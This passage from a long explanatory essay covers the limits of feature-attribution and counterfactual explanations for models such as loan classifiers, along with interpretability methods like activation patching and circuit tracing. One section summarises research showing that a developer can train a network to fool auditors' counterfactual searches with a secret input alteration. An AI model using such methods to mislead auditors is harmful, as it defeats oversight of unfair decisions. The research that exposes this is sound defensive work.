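so the score at x = 0.5 is +3 for both slopes. (The model needs steep joins between the pieces, but a slight change to the 2.25 makes up for them.) One can do the same for any slope and any target score: first choose the behavior near the applicant, then adjust the model elsewhere until the average comes out right.

Linearity extends the argument to many features. If a model is the sum of one such function per feature, each score depends only on its own feature's function, so one can reverse any of the slopes without changing any score. Knowing all the scores therefore doesn't help a reader determine the direction of a slope any more than knowing one does.

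*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs regression models with misleading SHAP scores and cites work that finds the same flaws in arbitrarily smooth models, not only in jagged ones.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete, but they are reliable only for very small changes. Knowing the slope at x = 0.5 would not have let a reader predict the output at x = 0.7, which is 2.25 in both models.

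### Running the model instead

The theorem covers tasks that people use scores for. One is finding recourse, which means checking whether some permitted change would produce a better output. Another is detecting spurious features, which means checking whether the output depends on something it shouldn't, such as the background of a photograph. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing there too.

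They propose instead to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. They show that this simple approach can outperform more complex scoring methods. For models A and B, running the model once at x = 2 is enough.

Harder questions need more runs of the model, but often not very many. Suppose a bank wants to know whether any change within certain limits would get an applicant approved. If at least 1% of the permitted changes would, 300 random tries have about a 95% chance of finding one. If all 300 fail, successful changes are probably rare but may still exist. Computing interventional SHAP scores also involves running the model on many altered inputs, so anyone who can compute the scores could have used those runs to answer the question directly, but an applicant who receives only the scores can't.

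### How far the theorem reaches

Sensitivity and specificity are defined here by the worst model in a collection, so the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't imply that scores mislead people about most models. Experiments are needed to find out whether positive scores usually go with rising outputs in the models that banks actually train. If they do, a reader who relies on this pattern will usually be right.

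A reader may also know something about the model besides its scores. Suppose a bank designs its model so that a higher income never lowers the output. The reader can then rule out Model A, which breaks this rule, and infer that raising income won't lower the output. But that inference follows from the design rule alone, and the score still doesn't show how much the output would rise.

A SHAP score is, by definition, a feature's share of the difference between this output and the average output. The theorem also doesn't affect this use of the score, and someone who reads it only this way can't be wrong. The mistake is using the score to predict how the output would change if the feature changed.

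### Useful advice and stable advice

Bilodeau and colleagues' result applies only to complete and linear methods, which excludes counterfactual explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove a result about every method that assigns a number to each feature. It also covers counterfactual explanations, since subtracting the original input from the altered one gives a number for each feature.

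They consider two things that a person might want from such a list. One is that it should be useful for recourse. Suppose that an applicant can move at most a distance δ from her current input x, perhaps with further limits, such as that her age can't fall. The method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a satisfactory output is within her reach, its scores point towards one:

φ(x) = α (y − x)

for some α > 0 and some reachable input y with a satisfactory output. This is a lenient requirement. Any successful direction will do, the length of the arrow doesn't matter, and the scores can be anything at all for someone who has no way to succeed.

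The other is robustness, which Fokkema and colleagues define as continuity, meaning that a small enough change in the input must change the scores only slightly. Robustness matters because people with nearly identical applications should get similar advice.

Each property is easy to achieve alone. But if a goal depends only on the outputs before and after the change, and is neither impossible nor already met by everyone, then there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

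The model can be as simple as f(x) = x². Suppose that a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right by 2 changes the output by

(x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4

which is at least 1 when x is −0.75 or more. By symmetry, moving left works when x is 0.75 or less. Someone below −0.75 therefore needs a negative score, which points left, and someone above 0.75 needs a positive one. In between, both directions work, so the score can have either sign but can't be zero, because zero doesn't point anywhere. A continuous score that is negative at one end and positive at the other has to pass through zero on the way. So either it jumps, or it leaves somebody without advice.

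SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, is an example of the second kind of failure. For f(x) = x², its score is 2x, which is continuous and has the correct sign for raising the output everywhere except x = 0. There the score is zero, although either increasing or decreasing x would raise the output.

Fokkema and colleagues also give a more practical example, inspired by van Erven's attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch transport card. An automated check computes the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and rejects the picture if this is too small. They compared the scores that several methods gave to the pixels of two rejected pictures. In both cases a darker background would have helped. For one picture, following the scores from the gradient methods or from one of two versions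 of LIME would have led to a successful change. For the other, every method gave all pixels the same score, which was large and positive for one version of LIME, slightly negative for SHAP and zero for the rest. Making the whole picture lighter or darker leaves the contrast unchanged, so none of these scores would have helped.

One objection to testing SHAP this way is that, under the definition of recourse sensitivity, a negative score counts as advice to lower the feature. In the first invented loan model, an applicant with a low income had a score of −0.25 for income but needed a higher income, and nobody would read the minus sign as advice to earn less. Reversing the signs would fix this example but not the general problem, because the theorem covers every way of producing a list of numbers, including any continuous rule that converts SHAP scores into advice.

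### Ways round the conflict

Counterfactual explanations that report the nearest input with a satisfactory output always satisfy recourse sensitivity, so they must sometimes fail to be robust. Suppose a model rejects every point inside a circle. The shortest way out from any point other than the centre is directly away from the centre, so two people just on opposite sides of it get opposite advice.

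Under fairly weak conditions, these jumps occur only where two or more alternatives are equally near. Fokkema and colleagues warn against ignoring such points as rare, because everyone close to one has a near neighbor who gets very different advice, and in extreme cases everyone could be close to one.

The conflict disappears if the satisfactory inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Each applicant then has a single nearest satisfactory point, which moves smoothly as the applicant's input changes. The region is convex for a linear model that accepts everyone above a threshold, but adding one squared feature can make it non-convex. Fokkema and colleagues consider the restriction to convex regions unworkable in general.

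They find it more promising to change what the explanation contains. One option is to describe the input with more abstract features in which the model is linear. Another is to report several successful directions, or all of them, instead of one. In the x² example, a person near the middle would learn that moving left and moving right both work. As x increases past 0.75, moving left drops off the list but moving right stays on it, so the advice never has to switch from one to the other. Baron's proposal to give people a full list of causes would have a similar advantage.

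If only one property can be kept, Fokkema and colleagues would choose recourse over robustness. This seems right. Two people with nearly identical inputs can get opposite advice and both succeed by following it, and each counterfactual is true. Inconsistent advice may look arbitrary or unfair, but a score of zero at x = 0 would give a person the false impression that nothing can be done.

Another kind of instability appears when a bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are closely correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that the scores add up. If income and savings nearly always rise together, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and the next may produce an equally accurate model that relies more on savings.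 A faithful ranking would have to put income first for one model and savings first for the other, so it could not stay the same after retraining, as a stable ranking must. The core of the proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer. Allowing ties in the ranking could avoid the contradiction. The result also does not rule out a faithful ranking for one particular model, which is what an applicant refused by that model needs.

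### Scores built from counterfactuals

If ordinary scores don't support counterfactuals, one can build a score from counterfactuals instead. In *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) do this for decisions such as loan refusals. They call a new feature value a counterfactual cause if entering it, with everything else unchanged, would reverse the refusal.

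Sometimes no change to a single feature will change a model's decision. Suppose a bank lends only to people with both high income and high savings, and an applicant has neither. Low income or low savings is enough for the bank to refuse her, so raising only one of them would not change the decision. A test that changes one feature at a time would therefore find no cause for the refusal.

The remedy is to allow some preparation. First change her savings to high, which still leaves her refused. Now changing her income would get her the loan. Her income is then an actual cause, and the features that one had to change first (here just her savings) form its contingency set. Its responsibility, a measure that Bertossi and colleagues take from Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, is

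responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + size of the smallest contingency set)

so her income has a responsibility of ½. By the same reasoning, so do her savings. A feature that would reverse the decision alone has a responsibility of 1, and one that could never help has 0. Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, describes causes with an empty contingency set as strong and the others as weaker, because they need the company of other changes. They resemble what Baron calls parts of a cause.

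Responsibility can distinguish between two banks that SHAP can't tell apart. A bank that lends to anyone with high income or high savings would also refuse this applicant, and her two SHAP scores are equal at both banks. But at this second bank each feature has a responsibility of 1, because changing either one would be enough for her to get the loan.

Judea Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency separate the two banks in another way. For low income as a cause of refusal, they are:

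- necessity: among people with low incomes who were refused, the probability that a high income would have got them the loan
- sufficiency: among people with high incomes who were approved, the probability that a low income would have got them refused

If the four combinations of income and savings are equally common, the scores for her income at the two banks are:

| The bank lends to people with | SHAP | Responsibility | Necessity | Sufficiency |
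|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income or high savings | −0.375 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| High income and high savings | −0.125 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

At the bank that requires both high income and high savings, a low income always leads to refusal, but raising it helps only the half of refused low-income people who have high savings. Our applicant's savings are low, so the probability of necessity for people with her exact entries is 0. Like SHAP scores, these probabilities can be correct for a group but wrong for a member of it, unless one calculates them for people with the same values of all the features that matter.

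### What responsibility guarantees and costs

If a feature has a responsibility of 1, some change to that feature alone would reverse the decision. If its responsibility is ½, no change to it alone would reverse the decision, but changing it together with one other feature could. The score doesn't include the new values needed, though the search used to compute it will have found them.

RESP, the score that Bertossi and colleagues recommend, weakens this guarantee to avoid odd explanations. In their example, a bank's records include a customer who got the loan and was exactly like the applicant except that he was born in Luxembourg. Birthplace is therefore a counterfactual cause, but hardly a helpful one. RESP accounts for how common the successful values are. When the contingency set is empty, RESP equals the probability that a random replacement value would reverse the refusal. Otherwise,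 it equals the corresponding probability divided by one plus the number of features in the set.

This makes the score depend on the data again. At the bank that requires both features to be high, half of the replacement values for income are high, so the RESP score for income is ½ ÷ 2 = ¼. A feature that could reverse the decision by itself, but only with a quarter of its values, would also score ¼, so the score doesn't show whether changing one feature would be enough. Reporting the contingency set along with the score would show this.

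The same calculation shows which part of a SHAP score is a true counterfactual about the individual. Bertossi and colleagues prove that this part, which compares knowing every feature with knowing every feature except one, equals the RESP score for an empty contingency set divided by the number of features. SHAP then adds comparisons in which other features are also unknown, so one cannot tell from the total how large this part was.

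Computing responsibility takes few model runs when the contingency set is small. For a model with 23 features and seven possible values for each, trying every change to one feature takes about 140 runs, every change to two features about 9,000, and every change to three about 380,000. Bertossi and colleagues used a credit dataset with 23 features and allowed at most one feature in the contingency set. Of the 1,020 people whom their model classified as high risks, 101 got no explanation, because changing one or two features would not have changed their classification.

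Exact SHAP scores aren't necessarily easier to compute. If the features are independent, computing the scores can be at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, even when one can see how the classifier works. No known method counts those solutions quickly for every formula.

RESP replaces feature values, which can create combinations that the bank has never seen. Hardly any real past customers match the applicant on all features except one. If RESP used only real customers, with 10,000 records and 30 features that take ten values each, Bertossi and colleagues' bound implies that a random applicant would have at most about a 2 in 10,000 chance of getting an explanation with eight or fewer features in the contingency set. (They print 2 in 100,000, which doesn't follow from their formula.) They therefore treat the features as independent when they compute RESP, and run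 the model on unrealistic inputs, as interventional SHAP does.

### When the same function has different causes

All of the scores so far depend only on a model's inputs and outputs, which are sometimes not enough. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary Old Boys' Club Bank. The bank checks men's credit records and lends to those who pass, but it rejects anyone who is not a man without checking their credit. A woman with bad credit applies, and the bank rejects her.

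Changing only her credit would not have helped, and neither would changing only her gender, since the bank would then have checked her credit and refused her for that. In terms of inputs and outputs, this is the earlier case of two features that are each enough for a refusal, so each gets a responsibility of ½. SHAP also gives them equal scores. Urbaniak and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's reliance on correlation, but interventional scores, which ignore correlation, would be equal too, because swapping the two features leaves the function unchanged.

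Yet the bank never looked at her credit record, so it seems wrong to say that she was refused because of it. Another bank could check everyone's credit first and reject women afterwards. It would make the same decisions, but this applicant would have been refused at the credit check.

To capture the difference, Urbaniak and colleagues use a later definition of actual causes by Halpern, which allows one to hold intermediate steps at their actual values while changing a possible cause. The relevant step here is whether the applicant failed a credit check. She didn't, because she never had one. If one holds that fixed and changes her gender, the bank's procedure gives her the loan. Changing her credit doesn't reverse the decision, whichever steps one holds fixed. Her gender was therefore an actual cause, and her credit was not.

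This verdict is a poor guide to action, since a man with her credit record would also have been refused. Reaching it requires imagining a man with bad credit who somehow didn't fail the check. But it identifies what the bank acted on, which matters if she wants to complain of discrimination.

Applying Halpern's definition may require trying every set of possible causes with every set of steps to hold fixed, and the number of sets doubles with each extra variable. Urbaniak and colleagues replace this search with random sampling. Their score, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), repeatedly picks some possible causes to change and some other variables to hold fixed. For each sample, it checks whether the outcome would have persisted if the possible causes had kept their values, and whether it would have been different if they had changed. It combines the two results and averages over all samples.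 In the example of the Old Boys' Club Bank, PCI ranks gender above credit only if it holds intermediate steps fixed; otherwise, it ranks credit first.

They prove that, under certain conditions, a possible cause has a positive PCI exactly when it is an actual cause by Halpern's definition. The proof applies to the true average, but an estimate from a limited number of samples can miss a cause that shows up only when a rare combination of variables is held fixed. In the worst case, finding such a cause takes as much work as a full search. In their tests, which allowed an hour of computing time, the full search failed to finish with 17 variables. PCI reached its limit somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and with 89 it identified the right causes 85% of the time.

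The score also depends on how often the analyst changes each variable, how often they hold it fixed and which alternative values they try. Urbaniak and colleagues regard this as useful because the analyst can give less weight to freak circumstances. They compare dropping a lit match beside a petrol pump with dropping one far away, where it sets fire to a passing squirrel that then runs to the pump. Under Halpern's definition, the match is a cause of the fire at the pump in both cases, but PCI can assign it less responsibility in the second.

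A larger requirement is a causal model that includes the intermediate steps and can simulate what would have happened if those steps had gone differently. A bank that wrote its own procedure, such as a credit check followed by a decision, already has one. For a neural network, someone would first have to work out which of its intermediate values correspond to steps like a credit check.

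## Experiments on models: changing inputs and internal parts

The theorems about scores concern the worst model in a collection, so they don't show how often scores mislead people about models trained on ordinary data. To find out, researchers calculate the scores, change an input or an internal part of the model, and run the model again.

### Large scores with no effect

Fernández-Loría and colleagues begin by defining what would explain a decision. A set of features explains it if replacing all of them with stand-in values changes the decision, and replacing only some of them doesn't. Let C(x) be the decision for an applicant x, and let x(E) be the same application after someone replaces the features in E. Then E is an explanation when

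C(x(E)) ≠ C(x), and C(x(E′)) = C(x) for every smaller set E′ inside E

The replacement value is often the feature's average, so an explanation might be that the bank refused an applicant because her income was below average. The second condition excludes unnecessary features, such as shoe size, which counts as part of a cause under Baron's definition. A decision can have several explanations or none.

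This is a narrower test than Woodward's, because it tries only one new value for each feature. If an applicant's income is already average, replacing it with the average changes nothing, so income can't appear in any explanation, even though a very high income might have got her the loan.

One of their small examples has three features, each equal to 1, with 0 as the stand-in. A system acts whenever this number is at least 1:

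A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

Here the number is 22, and the SHAP scores are 6, 6 and 10. The third feature, A₃, adds 0 when it comes first, 10 when it comes second and 20 when it comes last, which averages to 10. Although A₃ has the largest score, removing it from every input would not change any of the system's decisions. With or without A₃, the number is at least 1 if A₁ or A₂ is present and 0 if neither is.

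The mismatch arises because the SHAP scores are computed for the number, while the system's decision depends on whether that number passes a threshold. SHAP scores for the decision itself are ½, ½ and 0. These are correct about A₃, but they don't show whether changing one feature would be enough to change the decision. The same was true of the two banks with identical SHAP scores.

### Loans, advertisements and donations

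Fernández-Loría and colleagues then looked for the same problems in real data. In their first case study, they took 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest from LendingClub and trained a logistic regression on 70% of them. They simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 23%, and calculated SHAP scores for its decisions.

Loan size had the largest importance score for all four refused applicants with published results. But the first applicant's refusal had six explanations and the fourth's had fifteen, and the only one they shared was that the loan was too large. The first applicant, who wanted $28,000, would also have been approved with an average income and average length of credit history.

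For the fourth applicant, they then let only income and loan size vary. Each feature scored 0.5, and changing either would have reversed the refusal. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes to be approved, but each feature still scored 0.5.

Their own explanations, like SHAP scores, depend on which comparison somebody chooses. When they replaced each figure with the value expected for an approved applicant with otherwise similar details, the size of the loan disappeared from all the explanations, since similar people ask for similar sums. The first applicant's only explanation was now an income $32,568 lower than expected. Unlike a SHAP score, though, a counterfactual explanation can state the replacement value, and anyone with access to the model can enter that value and check the result.

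Some of the altered applications are impossible. With a fixed interest rate and term, the size of a loan determines the monthly instalment, but the explanation reduces the loan and leaves the instalment unchanged. The counterfactual is still true of the lender's formula. It is also sound advice here, because a lower instalment counts in the first applicant's favour, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

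The second case study used the Facebook Likes of 587,745 people. A model used Likes for 10,822 pages to predict whether each person was over 50, and an imaginary firm sent advertisements to the 1% with the highest predicted probabilities. One of them was a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. Fernández-Loría and colleagues ran SHAP on this decision five times and got five different lists of the three most important pages. Only Paul McCartney was on all five. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and found, among other explanations, that the firm would not have targeted this person if any one of five Likes had been missing: those for Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen and the website Brain Pickings.

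The lists changed because SHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling when there are too many combinations of features to try. The exact values are fixed, and the lists agreed once the researchers used eight times as many samples. The counterfactuals showed that at least five pages could each reverse the decision alone, so their true scores were probably close together and small sampling errors could change their ranking. Any list of three would also leave out some pages that mattered just as much. Across 500 targeted users, the lists became less consistent as the number of Likes grew.

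In the third case study, a veterans' charity decides whom to ask for money. One model predicts the probability that a household will donate, another predicts the amount, and the charity writes to the 5% of households with the highest product of the two. For one household, the average size of its past gifts had a negative SHAP score in the model of amounts, which would suggest that it counted against writing to them, yet it appeared in all six explanations of the decision to write. Being a male veteran had one of the largest scores but appeared in none of the explanations.

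This household is a real case in which a feature had a large score but appeared in no explanation of the decision. The comparison is slightly unfair to SHAP, because these scores explained the two predictions separately, while the counterfactuals explained the decision that combined them. Still, anyone who read the scores as reasons for the letter would have been wrong about both features.

### Whether top-ranked features are necessary or sufficient

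Measuring how common these failures are takes more than a handful of cases. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested 200 random inputs from each of three data sets, one on incomes and two on credit. They ranked the features with LIME and SHAP, then tested the top three with the counterfactual search by Wachter and colleagues and with DiCE, which looks for a varied set of counterfactuals.

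To measure how necessary a feature was, they let the search change only that feature and counted how many of the requested counterfactuals it found. To measure sufficiency, they held the feature fixed, let the other features change, and recorded how far the success rate fell. If a feature were fully sufficient for the output, no change to the other features could reverse that output.

In the German credit data, which have 20 features, none of the top three reached 50% on necessity, and they often fell below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three together succeeded almost every time. The top features weren't sufficient either. In both the German and income data, holding one of them fixed hardly reduced the success rate.

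LendingClub was a partial exception. Its data include a loan grade, which the company assigns to indicate how likely a borrower is to repay. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of applicants and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual. Even for LendingClub, the sufficiency of the top feature stayed below 20%.

These tests are harsh in two ways. They compare one feature with all the features outside the top three (one against seventeen in the German data), and Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that this probably affects the result. The tests also require up to eight different counterfactuals, though a feature with two possible values can supply only one. Some of the decline in necessity as the number requested rises is due to this limit, so the figures for a single counterfactual are more informative.

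Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary, though education, which LIME usually ranked second in the income data, was an exception. So if someone can change only one feature, the top one will usually be a better guess than the third. But there's no good reason to expect that change to work, or to rule out a low-ranked feature. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports a similar failure in a wider group of methods, many of which didn't reliably identify necessary or sufficient features.

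The methods disagreed more when the model had more features. Mothilal and colleagues examined a model with over 200 features that predicted whether a hospital would admit a patient. SHAP ranked demographic features highest, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, and the counterfactuals from DiCE highlighted the triage assessment.

### Scores from sets of counterfactuals

One response is to generate many counterfactuals and count what changes in them. Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025), in *FLEX*, score a feature by the share of counterfactuals that alter it, for one case, for a group of similar cases or for the whole data set. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, also use the failures. They generate 50 altered inputs that change the classification and 50 that don't, and estimate how each feature's values are distributed in the two sets, p and q. The score is

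1 − (area under the lower of p and q) ÷ (area under the higher of p and q)

It is 0 if the feature takes the same values in both sets, and 1 if the two sets of values don't overlap.

Both papers compare their scores with SHAP:

| Method | Data | Model | Agreement with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 12,316 traffic accidents in Addis Ababa | Random forest | Same top three, in a different order |
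| FLEX | 4,269 loan applications | Random forest | Same top three, in the same order |
| CID | Diabetes | Logistic regression | 57% of the top four in common |
| CID | Heart disease | Random forest | 33% of the top four in common |

The diabetes data have only eight features, so two random lists of four would share half their features on average. The CID and SHAP lists share 57%, barely more than random lists would, while the SHAP and LIME lists share 84%.

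Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is right, so Conti and colleagues also replaced the top-ranked features with their averages, one after another, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. On the diabetes data, CID scored 0.54 and SHAP 0.13, with wide margins of error. SHAP's low score is surprising because, in a logistic regression, an interventional score for the log odds equals the change that such a replacement makes. Replacing features in the order of these scores, starting with those that most favour the prediction, therefore makes the probability fall at least as fast as any other order. SHAP's poor result must come from how Conti and colleagues calculated or ranked its scores. They may have ranked them by size and ignored the sign, which would replace some features that had been holding the probability down.

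FLEX and SHAP ranked the same features at the top, but their rankings differed more further down the list. In the loan data, income ranked fourth with SHAP and seventh with FLEX. Feature importance also varied between groups. For accidents similar to one with a highly experienced driver, the FLEX scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with those for the whole data set.

Counting changes also has drawbacks. Keshtmand and colleagues didn't let the search change a driver's age or sex, so these features had to score zero, however much the model used them. Race was hidden from Alex in the same way. The scores also leave out the new values, which an ordinary reader may guess wrongly. In the group with experienced drivers, 42% of the counterfactuals changed the driver's experience. These drivers were all in the highest category, so any change had to be a reduction. Keshtmand and colleagues still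 call it surprising that less experience would make an accident less severe, and suggest that experienced drivers may be overconfident and could be retested. But the counterfactuals don't show that retesting anyone would make the roads safer, whatever the model does with experience.

### Counterfactuals from a dishonest developer

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), by Dylan Slack and colleagues, shows that a developer can deliberately train a neural network to give misleading counterfactual explanations. Most counterfactual searches start at the applicant's input and move step by step towards a different decision, so a slightly different starting point can lead to a very different answer. The developer exploits this sensitivity during training. An auditor who runs the search on ordinary applications finds that two groups need changes of similar size, but when someone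 adds a small, secret alteration to one group's applications, the search finds much smaller changes that would succeed.

The attack worked against four counterfactual methods: the search by Wachter and colleagues, a version of it that changes fewer features, DiCE, and a method that steers towards typical examples. A companion paper, *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), shows that developers can manipulate feature importance scores too.

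The counterfactuals remain true under the attack, since the model does give each altered input the other decision. But the search's failure to find a nearer counterfactual doesn't show that none exists. This matters to anyone who relies on a counterfactual to learn how much they need to change, but not to someone who only wants to know whether a stated change would work.

### What a fair test would require

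Many of these experiments remove the features with the highest scores and measure how much the output changes. Sarpong and Commey describe this as one of several tests of faithfulness, meaning whether a score reflects what the model does, and note that the tests aren't equivalent. One test checks only whether the scores add up to the difference between two outputs. SHAP passes this test automatically, whether or not its scores predict the effect of a change.

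Removal also raises again the concern about running a model on inputs unlike its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this in its definition of faithfulness. A score is faithful for a given family of interventions if it predicts their effects to within a stated margin and the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. For example, hiding words is a valid test of a language model only if its training included texts with hidden words.

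The training requirement is too strict for an applicant who only wants to know what the bank's program would do with her altered form. To meet it, developers would also have to plan for explanations before training the model, which nobody did for the lenders in these experiments.

Conti and colleagues say the underlying difficulty is the lack of a "ground truth", a list of correct scores to compare other scores with. The formula with A₁, A₂ and A₃ avoids this problem because readers can see from it that A₃ never affects the decision, so a score of 10 is misleading. Checking this in a trained network would require examining its internal parts.

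### Changing a network from the inside

Páez complained that counterfactuals about inputs leave out the mechanism. A neural network has one in at least a modest sense, since it turns the input into a series of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. Researchers can read these numbers, and they can also overwrite them. The usual technique is activation patching, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain with a language model that has to complete a sentence:

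1. Give the model the text "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to", which it completes with "John". Then give it the same text with the names swapped. Record the activations both times.
2. Run the first text again, but overwrite the activations of one component with those it had for the swapped text. Leave the rest of the computation alone.
3. See whether the model now favours "Mary" over "John".

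If it does, that component affects which name the model chooses. This is an intervention in the ordinary sense because the researcher sets the activation and the later layers compute with it.

Joshi and colleagues follow Judea Pearl in sorting claims about networks into three levels. Observation supports claims about correlations. Intervention supports claims about the average effect of a change over some set of prompts. Counterfactual claims are about what the output of one particular run would have been if some activation had been different.

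People often claim more than their method supports. For example, a simple classifier can read a word's part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT with over 97% accuracy, but this doesn't show that BERT uses that information. When researchers removed it from the activations, BERT predicted words nearly as well as before.

Patching can also mislead when components are redundant. Suppose two components both write "John", and the model answers "John" if at least one of them does. Each looks unimportant when erased alone, because the answer stays the same, though erasing both would change it. Similarly, a bank that lends to anyone with high income or high savings would still lend to an applicant with both who lost one of them. A patch that changes the answer shows that the component can produce the change, but not that it is the only one that can. Joshi and colleagues therefore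 object when researchers find *a* circuit, a group of components that together produce some behaviour, and call it *the* circuit. They recommend both putting a component's normal activations into a disrupted run to see if the behaviour returns and putting disrupted activations into a normal run to see if it disappears.

To see how common such overstatement is, they examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that 53.5% used language that could imply more than the method established. They counted "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, though many researchers use these phrases loosely, and a more lenient coding lowered the figure to 47%. Language models classified the claims, and seven of the models agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was.

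Joshi and colleagues also place SHAP, LIME and gradients on the level of observation, because these methods don't intervene on the process that generated the data. It's true that they don't change borrowers or their finances. But Joshi and colleagues count changing a model's prompt as an intervention, and SHAP likewise runs the model on changed inputs. Interventional SHAP scores therefore summarise interventions on the model's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues argued, even if they are a poor guide to the effect of any particular change.

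### Analysis: counterfactuals about a single run

Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching usually can't establish a counterfactual about one run. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have said if its fifth-layer activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". They say that answering this requires first inferring the hidden factors behind the original run and then holding them fixed while changing the activations, and that this takes a structural causal model, which patching doesn't provide.

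This requirement makes sense for patients, whose hidden characteristics affect how they respond to a drug. But a network's owner can record everything that affects its output. Mothilal and colleagues treat the trained model as the structural causal model, and the owner can treat its layers the same way. The owner can replace the fifth layer's activations, keep everything else fixed, and run the network again. If it answers "Rome", then it is true that the network would have answered "Rome" in the original run if the fifth layer had had those activations.

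People often go on to draw conclusions that the experiment doesn't establish, for instance that the fifth layer encodes location. The patch replaced every activation in the layer at once, and those activations may also have carried the age of the building or the fact that the sentence was about a tourist attraction. The researcher knows exactly which activations changed, but not how the rest of the network used them.

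### Finding a fact and changing it

Work on language models in the early 2020s shows how much these two kinds of knowledge can differ. Researchers used a form of patching called causal tracing to find the layers where a model seemed to store facts, such as the city a landmark is in. When they edited the weights in those layers, the model began to output a different fact. This result seemed to show that the tracing had identified where to edit.

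Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by editing facts at many layers and comparing the results with the tracing. Editing often worked well in layers where the tracing had found little, and the tracing results gave almost no guidance about which layer was best to edit. The tracing had correctly measured the effect of restoring a layer's activations, but changing the layer's weights is a different intervention, and the effect of one doesn't necessarily predict the effect of the other. Treating a SHAP score as a forecast of what will happen when a feature is changed is a similar mistake.

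### Tracing a computation

More recent work tries to trace the steps between a model's input and its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They wanted to know whether the model works out the state, Texas, before it answers "Austin".

They built a substitute for parts of the network from units that are easier to interpret, and traced which units contributed to which. One path ran from Dallas to a group of units for Texas, and from there to Austin. Another went more directly from Dallas to Austin. In the original model, they then replaced the activity that corresponded to Texas with activity that corresponded to California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

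This is much closer to what Páez asked for than a list of important words. A score could show that "Dallas" and "capital" both mattered, but not that the model went through an intermediate step that isn't in the text. The experiment also supports the prediction that putting in another state should produce that state's capital, even in cases the researchers hadn't traced.

Like any surrogate model, the substitute may calculate some things differently from the original, so the researchers checked the step on the original network. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for this question, the route through Texas is real but is not the whole mechanism, because there is also a direct path from Dallas.

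### Importance scores for internal parts

Networks have too many internal parts to trace each one by hand, so researchers have started to score these parts as well as inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to 116 internal features of a language model. These features are patterns of activations rather than inputs, and are found by an algorithm that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few such patterns. The experiment compares each feature's score with how the output changes when researchers add more of that pattern, which is called steering.

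The size of the scores correlated with the size of the effects at about 0.26 in a linear set-up and 0.28 in a set-up with a small neural network. The scores' correlation with the direction of the effects was not distinguishable from zero in either set-up. In the linear set-up, the model's weights correlated much more strongly with direction, at 0.41.

This may be because, in a linear model, the sign of an interventional score, β (x − μ), depends on both the weight β and whether the feature is above or below its average, while the model's response to steering depends only on β.

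A score that perfectly predicted the effect of steering would still not show what a part does. Suppose a unit in one bank's network is active if an applicant has both high income and high savings, and a unit in another bank's network is active if the applicant has either. Each bank lends when its unit is active. For an applicant with both, switching the unit off reverses the decision at either bank, so any score based on that test is the same for the two units. Telling them apart requires trying other values, such as each unit's activation for an applicant who has only a high income. With that value copied in, the first bank refuses the loan and the second still grants it.

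A more systematic version of this test begins with a hypothesis about the steps of the computation, such as "find the state, then find its capital". Researchers match each step to a pattern of activations, swap that pattern between many pairs of inputs, and check whether the outputs change as the hypothesis predicts. Joshi and colleagues discuss one such method, distributed alignment search. If the outputs do change as predicted, the hypothesis correctly describes the network's behavior under the swaps tested, but a different hypothesis might also fit the results.

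## Experiments with people who receive explanations

Experimenters can ask people the what-if questions that Páez uses to test understanding. They show people some of a model's outputs, with or without explanations, and then ask them to predict its outputs for new inputs. The share of correct answers measures understanding. Many experimenters also ask people how well they feel they understand the model, how satisfied they are with the explanations, or how much they trust the model. These ratings differ from measured understanding because someone can feel sure and still predict badly.

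### Small gains and strong preferences

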